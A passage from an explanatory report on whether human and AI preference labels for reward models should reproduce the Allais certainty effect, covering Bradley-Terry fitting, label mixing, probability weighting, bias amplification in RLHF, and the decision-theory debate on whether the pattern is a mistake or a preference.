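*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a drawback of this approach, which is that labels without error give the order of the results but not the distances between them. In one example, a safe action always earns 0, while a risky action has an equal chance of earning a prize or losing 10. A labeller that always prefers the better result ranks the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But on average, the risky action is worse than the safe one with a prize of 9 and better with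 a prize of 11.

A reward model can infer how far apart two results are in value from a labeller's errors, because labellers make more mistakes when the results are close. AI labellers may make too few errors for this to work well. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias", the reverse of the usual description of human feedback. Soft labels would help if their probabilities reflected real differences in value. Otherwise the reward model needs labels that compare gambles, which are the labels where a certainty effect can appear.

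### Consistent labels and mixed labels

If the labeller always maximises expected value, none of its labels favours the safer option in either problem. Both kinds of reward model can fit these labels, but neither has a finite best fit, because widening the riskier option's lead always makes the labels more probable. In practice, the gap between the scores grows until training stops. If an outcome-averaging model stops at D = −8, it predicts that the safer option is chosen 0.03% of the time in the first problem and 12% in the second. This small negative shift arises only because training is unfinished.

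Such labels also reveal little about the value of money. They show that r(3,000) is less than 0.8 times r(4,000). This is true both for someone who values money in proportion to its amount and for someone who is mildly cautious, so a reward model trained on these labels could learn either valuation.

Developers sometimes combine human and AI labels, partly because some research found that AI feedback alone made answers less correct. Suppose half the labels in each problem come from people who choose in the 1979 proportions and half from the expected-value labeller. The safer option then gets 40% of the labels in the first problem and 17.5% in the second.

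| Source of the labels | Shares in the labels | Whole-description model | Outcome-averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the 1979 shares | 80% and 35% | 80% and 35% | 75% and 57% |
| Expected-value maximiser | 0% and 0% | Towards 0% in both | Towards 0% in both |
| Half from each | 40% and 17.5% | 40% and 17.5% | 33% and 46% |

The mixture shows a shift of 0.225, half the human shift, and a whole-description model reproduces it. But the majority favours the riskier option in both problems, so the stricter test, which looks only for a change of majority, does not detect the anomaly. This happens whenever fewer than 62.5% of the labels come from people whose choices match the 1979 shares. Calculating the shift separately for each source of labels would reveal the anomaly.

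The outcome-averaging model's best fit to the mixture is D = −0.71, which predicts 33% and 46%, a shift of −0.13. The labels have a weakened human pattern, but the model's predictions look like a reversed one. Its underlying values are consistent, and the negative shift again comes from the logistic rule.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry model is the binary logit model that economists use for individual choices. When labellers differ, using it also means assuming a particular way of combining their preferences. The pooled labels can then show an anomaly that no individual labeller has. Suppose 60% of labellers give the safer option a utility 2 higher than the riskier one when the safer option is certain, and the other 40% give the riskier option a utility 8 higher. Both differences shrink to a quarter of their size when neither option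 is certain. The first group's share of safer choices then falls from 88% to 62%, while the second group's rises from almost 0% to 12%. The pooled share falls from 53% to 42%, so a whole-description model learns a difference of 0.11 in favour of the safer option in the first case and 0.32 in favour of the riskier one in the second. This reversal violates independence, although every labeller's underlying preferences satisfy it.

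### Reward models that allow for the anomaly

A developer could keep the averaging and let the model represent the certainty effect, most simply by adding a bonus to any option whose outcome is certain. The labels comparing two risky options then determine the money values, with $3,000 worth 5.5 when $4,000 is worth 10. A bonus of 3.9 accounts for the labels that involve a sure sum, so the model fits both problems exactly.

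The bonus generalises badly, though. Even a sure dollar would score about 3.9, nearly as much as a 40% chance of $4,000. A whole-description model might learn a similar bonus from words such as "guaranteed", since its final layer can weight any feature in its representation. Liu and colleagues report in their survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback that this representation has 4,096 dimensions in Mistral 7B. Fitting the labels exactly therefore does not determine how the reward model will treat new gambles.

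Probability weighting is a more plausible addition. With Tversky and Kahneman's formula and γ = 0.61, decision weights replace the probabilities and the labels require

r(3,000) − 0.61 × r(4,000) = 1.39

0.29 × r(3,000) − 0.26 × r(4,000) = −0.62

With unrounded weights, r(3,000) = 8.8 and r(4,000) = 12.1 give an exact fit. $3,000 is then worth 0.72 times as much as $4,000, close to the ratio of 0.78 for the median student in Tversky and Kahneman's study. But γ = 0.8 also gives an exact fit, with values of about 24 and 31. One pair of problems can't determine both the weighting and the values, so the learner needs labels at many probabilities.

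Earlier research on learning rewards from behaviour supports this approach. Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), compared a learner that knew how a simulated person was irrational with one that assumed ordinary random error, as the Bradley-Terry model does. The wrong assumption harmed learning far more than the irrationality did. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), prove that even a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the learned reward. In their experiments, however, the reward error fell steadily as the assumed model came closer to the person's real behaviour. They studied demonstrations, in which a person performs the task, rather than preference labels.

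### A simulation with robot navigation

The closest test with preference labels is *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, July 2026), a preliminary study that simulated a robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways and open spaces. In each scene the robot could take one of seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. Because the pedestrians' movements varied, the researchers ran each action 50 times and treated the 50 results as the action's lottery. Five features described each result, including the distance to the nearest pedestrian, progress towards the goal and the number of collisions.

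Simulated labellers, which were formulas rather than people or language models, then compared pairs of actions. One maximised expected utility. Two followed cumulative prospect theory, the first with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters and the second with stronger loss aversion and probability weighting. All three had the same true weights on the five features and made errors according to the Bradley-Terry rule.

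The researchers trained two learners on each labeller's verdicts. One assumed expected utility and estimated only the feature weights. The other assumed cumulative prospect theory and estimated that theory's parameters along with the feature weights. The researchers judged each learner by its regret, the value lost when the learned model, instead of the labeller's true model, chose the robot's action in new scenes. They averaged regret over five random seeds.

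| Simulated labeller | Learner with lower regret |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | Expected utility |
| Prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's parameters | Prospect theory |
| Prospect theory, stronger distortions | Prospect theory |

With both prospect-theory labellers, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily as it received more labels, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher. Tung and colleagues suggest that the expected-utility learner fits risk-sensitive choices by distorting the reward, as the outcome-averaging model does when it overvalues $3,000. With the expected-utility labeller, the prospect-theory learner's extra parameters were a disadvantage, probably because it needed more data to estimate them.

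The simulation can't show that probability weighting caused the difference. The expected-utility learner modelled value as a weighted sum of the features, so it could not represent loss aversion or any other dislike of risk. A fairer comparison would include a learner with a curved or kinked utility function, which would still follow expected utility theory and might close much of the gap.

The prospect-theory learner also had the advantage of assuming the exact formula that generated the labels. An AI labeller's choices may not follow that formula. Zhu and colleagues found that neither theory matched their map of Gemma's preferences, and they suggest that language models need new descriptive theories. A learner built on human prospect theory could therefore introduce new errors when trained on labels from such a model.

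Existing methods that borrow from prospect theory do not necessarily help. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one method for combining prospect theory with human feedback leaves out probability weighting. Without it, the method cannot represent the switch in an Allais problem.

### Training on formula-generated gamble labels

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) generated pairs of lotteries and used utility formulas, not an AI labeller, to label the preferred option in each pair. They then trained six open language models on these labels through direct preference optimization, which adjusts a language model without training a separate reward model.

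After training on labels from a prospect-theory value function, the models chose the labelled option in 85% to 93% of new pairs. The function itself would have chosen it in about 95%, because the labels contained random error. Putting up to 40 labelled examples in the prompt instead did not improve the models' accuracy.

This shows that preference labels can give a model a new attitude to risk, but not that they can give it a certainty effect. The researchers' rule for generating labels multiplied each utility by its stated probability, without weighting the probabilities, even for the prospect-theory labels. The labels therefore satisfied the independence axiom apart from random error. Repeating the experiment with probability weighting in the rule and matched Allais pairs among the test items would provide much of the missing evidence.

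On a questionnaire about risk in different areas of life, models trained on different risk attitudes differed most in financial risk-taking and much less in health, ethical, social or recreational risk-taking. A certainty effect learned from money gambles might likewise have little influence on advice about other subjects.

### From the reward model to the model it trains

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on biased labels, but their experiment included no Allais problems. They used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, each with an unbiased answer and a biased one. They simulated labellers who preferred the biased answer in a chosen proportion of cases, trained the reward model on those labels, and then used its scores to train a language model.

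The language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before this training, and 47.9% of the time after training on labels split evenly between the two answers. When three quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer, it gave the unbiased answer only 1.8% of the time, so its answers were biased more often than the labels it was trained on.

The usual training objective rewards high scores and penalises drift from the original model. Its best solution multiplies the original odds between two answers by e^(score difference / penalty weight). If the original model favours neither answer, a penalty weight of 1 makes the trained model give each answer with its Bradley-Terry probability, and a smaller weight makes those probabilities more extreme. For example, a whole-description reward model might score the safer option 1.39 higher than the alternative when the safer option is certain,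 and 0.62 lower when both options are risky. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the trained model recommends the safer option 99.9% of the time in the first case and 4% in the second. That is a difference of 96 percentage points, compared with 45 at a penalty weight of 1.

The mixed labels have the opposite result. Their differences of −0.41 and −1.55 give shares of 12% and almost 0%, so the shift shrinks from 0.225 to 0.12. The outcome-averaging model trained on purely human-pattern labels gives shares of 99.5% and 79%. The trained model then recommends the safer option in both problems, including the one where 65% of the labels were for the other option. As with hard labels, the amplification depends on which side of 50% each share is on.

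Horter and colleagues reduced the effect of biased labels by having a language model estimate how likely each label was to reflect a bias, and giving less weight to the likelier ones. With three biased labels for every unbiased one, the model trained this way gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time. Giving every label the same lower weight did not help. It could not have helped with a certainty effect, because a common weight rescales all the score differences without changing their signs.

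Their method worked best for biases that the judging model could recognise, and a certainty effect would be hard to recognise. Each of their questions had an answer that counted as unbiased, but in the common-ratio problem no single label is a mistake. It is reasonable to take the sure $3,000 in one comparison, or the 20% chance of $4,000 in the other. Only the two choices together violate the independence axiom, so a judge that sees one comparison at a time cannot detect the violation.

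## Whether AI labels should reproduce the human pattern

A labeller that removes the Allais pattern corrects people's choices if those choices are mistakes, but misreports them if they express what people care about. Economists and philosophers have argued about whether the choices are mistakes since 1952, when Maurice Allais presented his problem at a conference on risk in Paris. The human evidence in this section is about how people choose between gambles and value them. None of the researchers discuss AI labellers, so every application to labels here is an inference.

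### Savage's correction

Leonard Savage, a statistician who extended expected utility theory to events without stated odds, was at the conference. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) recounts that he first chose as most people do, taking the safer option in the first choice below and the riskier one in the second. The conflict is easier to see if the options are written as a lottery with 100 tickets.

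| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First choice, riskier | Nothing | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| Second choice, safer | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Second choice, riskier | Nothing | $2.5 million | Nothing |

Under Savage's sure-thing principle, his counterpart of the independence axiom, people should ignore tickets 12 to 100, because both options in each choice pay the same on them. The two choices have the same payoffs on tickets 1 to 11, so people should choose the safer option in both or in neither. Savage switched to the safer option in the second choice and wrote that he had "corrected an error". He compared his axioms to logic, where anyone who accepts certain propositions must also accept what follows from them.

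Pawitan and Lee ask why Savage changed his second choice and not his first. The principle requires the two choices to agree, but it doesn't determine which one is wrong. They suggest that changing the first might have been more consistent, because only a dislike of risk supported that choice, and none of his axioms implies one. But the axioms don't forbid it either, so he could have made either correction. He made the cautious one, which left him with the safer option in both choices, even though the riskier option's expected value was $195,000 higher in each.

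The philosopher John Broome has criticised arguments that presuppose people can meet the requirements of rationality by reasoning. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden conclude in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that Savage's reasoning withstands this criticism. His correction is therefore legitimate reasoning for someone who accepts the principle, but others may not accept it.

### Allais's prudent chooser and Buchak's theory

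Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, argues that Allais meant his problem to be about the "rational man", not the "real man". Economists now mostly treat it as evidence that expected utility theory describes people badly. Allais claimed that very prudent people make choices that violate the theory, and that some of them are familiar with probability theory, so ignorance of the odds can't be the whole explanation.

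Mongin reads Allais as more concerned with whether the person is rational than with whether the choices are. Mongin proposes experiments in the same spirit, which would record people's considered reasons as well as their choices and use the reasons to identify rational subjects. If these subjects endorse a decision rule, that counts in its favour, even if the rule violates the independence axiom.

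The philosopher Lara Buchak has since developed a theory that allows for this kind of prudence. In her risk-weighted expected utility, which Neth sets out, each person has a risk function r as well as beliefs and utilities. If a gamble gives the better of two outcomes with probability p, its value is

REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

The person counts the worse outcome in full, since they will get at least that much, and then adds the possible improvement multiplied by r(p). The function r rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. For a risk-averse person, r(p) is less than p whenever the improvement is uncertain, so the worse outcome gets more weight than its probability.

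Suppose someone values money in proportion to its amount and has the risk function r(p) = (p + p²)/2. In the common-ratio problem of 1979, this person values the options as follows:

| Problem | $3,000 option | $4,000 option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for sure or $4,000 at 80% | 1 × 3,000 = 3,000 | 0.72 × 4,000 = 2,880 | $3,000 |
| $3,000 at 25% or $4,000 at 20% | 0.156 × 3,000 = 469 | 0.12 × 4,000 = 480 | $4,000 |

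This is the majority pattern, and the person has not misjudged a probability or made an arithmetic error. The theory allows the switch but does not require it. With r(p) = p², for example, the same person would take the $3,000 option both times.

The formula resembles the probability weighting in prospect theory, but prospect theory only describes how people choose, while Buchak defends the risk function as an attitude that a rational person may have. Her defence fits people's overvaluation of long shots less well than some of their other choices. A risk function can reproduce this overvaluation if r(p) is above p when p is small, but it then gives the worse outcome less weight than its probability, so prudence no longer explains the choice. Allais's justification therefore doesn't apply to a labeller that overvalues long shots.

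### What people do when they can reconsider

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people correct themselves as Savage did. They presented axioms to 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates, as rules about unspecified lotteries, which were drawn as coloured circles. Subjects decided whether to let each rule determine their choices or to choose for themselves. They were also offered the opposite of each rule, to identify anyone who would accept any rule. Most subjects (83%) accepted the independence axiom, while 14% accepted its opposite.

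The subjects then chose between real lotteries, and 75% of those who had accepted independence broke it at least once. For each violation, the researchers showed these subjects the rule next to the conflicting choices and let them change either, both or neither. The researchers repeated the test online with 500 participants.

| Rule | Violations | Changed lottery choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
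|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The laboratory results give Savage some support. When subjects resolved a conflict between the independence axiom and their choices by changing only one of them, they kept the axiom about two thirds of the time. Online, however, participants changed their choices to fit the opposite rule just as often as to fit the axiom, so some of them may have been deferring to whatever rule was on the screen. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute the similar rates partly to noisier answers online.

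The online participants also took a cognitive reflection test, which consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. Those with below-average scores changed their lottery choices in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%, so they were about as likely to reject the axiom as to obey it. The test is a crude substitute for Mongin's group of rational subjects, but the results give no sign that more reflective people side with Savage.

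*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data for each axiom separately and allowed for repeated answers from the same person. It found evidence that people regard some violations as mistakes, such as circular preferences, but no such evidence for violations of independence. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine suggest that people may not recognise a violation of a complicated axiom even when someone points it out. A person who leaves a conflict in place has therefore not necessarily rejected the axiom.

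Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reached a conclusion closer to Allais's. They dropped the opposite rules, whose presence may have made the real ones look attractive by comparison. They also let all 237 subjects, including those who had never accepted the rule, revisit every choice. One of their four rules was branch independence, the part of the independence axiom that common-consequence problems test. Only 40% of subjects accepted it at the start, compared with 82% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory.

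About a quarter of the cases across the four rules were violations that the researchers could clearly classify. They counted 70% of these as intentional, because the subject ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it, and 30% as mistakes. Intentional violations also outnumbered mistakes for branch independence alone. This classification may overstate intention, because it counts anyone who declined a rule, broke it and then changed nothing as violating it on purpose, and a bored subject would do the same.

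The arguments people hear also affect what they endorse. In another experiment, 147 subjects made a pair of Allais-type choices and then read an argument against their choices. Of the 60 who had violated the sure-thing principle, 32 switched to obeying it, while 31 of the 87 who had obeyed it switched to the pattern Allais defended, so the overall rate of violations stayed at about 41%. An experiment that presented only Savage's argument would have made the violations look much more like mistakes.

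### Similar patterns without risk

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) gives a different reason to think that the human pattern is a mistake. Oprea asked people to value lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and guaranteed payments described in a similarly complicated way, such as 10% of $25 for sure. The guaranteed payment is worth exactly $2.50, whatever a person's attitude to risk.

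Subjects nevertheless valued the certain payments as if distorting probabilities, often as strongly as with lotteries. Subjects who showed more distortion in one task tended to show more in the other. Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour that motivates theories such as prospect theory comes from mistakes in dealing with complexity. He measured how subjects valued single options rather than how they chose in matched Allais pairs, so his result bears on the certainty effect to the extent that probability weighting causes it.

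Critics who reanalysed the data argue that the subjects were confused. Three quarters of them made errors on comprehension questions, and the similarity between the two tasks came from this group. They also valued a clearly worse option above a better one five to ten times as often as subjects in earlier studies. Defenders of the result answer that the correlation between the two tasks is about as strong among subjects who made no comprehension errors. Other critics object to the inference itself, because attitudes to risk can share features with other judgments and still be real attitudes to risk.

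The reanalysis weakens the claim that the distortions are equally strong when there is no risk. The correlation still suggests that some of what looks like an attitude to risk is difficulty with complicated descriptions. If so, a labeller that calculates correctly would remove a human error in that part of the pattern, and people who understood the calculation might prefer its answer to their own.

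### What each view implies for labels

If the Allais pattern is an error, labels should follow the choices people endorse on reflection, which can differ greatly from those that maximise expected value. Suppose the 1979 common-ratio shares came from 35% of people who took the safer option in both problems, 20% who took the riskier one in both, and 45% who switched from safer to riskier. If everyone who switched corrected their second choice, as Savage did, the safer option's share would be 80% in both problems. If they all changed their first choice instead, it would be 35% in both.

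The shift towards the sure option would be zero in either case, as it is for an expected-value labeller. But that labeller would contradict at least 35% of these people in both problems, even though their choices were consistent from the start. So we can't tell from a shift of zero whether a labeller has corrected people the way they would correct themselves.

A developer who holds the error view would therefore need to collect revised judgments. People, or a labeller predicting their judgments, would see both halves of a matched pair, learn that their verdicts conflict and have a chance to change them. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects left 40% to 47% of their conflicts with independence unresolved, so the developer would still have to decide whether to keep or discard such verdicts. The developer would also have to decide which arguments to present.

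If the pattern is a preference, the labels should preserve it. Soft labels of 80% and 35% would represent the 1979 respondents, while an expected-value labeller would contradict 80% of them in the first problem and 35% in the second. A preference would not justify hard labels that amplify the pattern, because these misreport the minority's choices in each problem. It would also rule out a reward model that averages over outcomes, which cannot represent the preference.

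Neither view supports replacing ordinary risk aversion with indifference to risk. Expected utility theory allows risk aversion, and so does Buchak's theory, which adds the risk function as a further source of caution. Oprea's account comes closest to supporting risk neutrality, because some apparent caution in experiments may result from complexity. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) address a similar problem by showing people their inconsistent choices in steps simple enough to be self-evident and letting them reconsider. They aim to separate people's real attitudes to risk from their mistakes without assuming that those attitudes are neutral.

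In the earlier example of a user deciding whether to settle or go to court, both Savage's theory and Buchak's allow the user to accept a settlement worth less than the lawsuit's expected value. A labeller that marks down advice to accept such a settlement is therefore not correcting a mistake under either theory.
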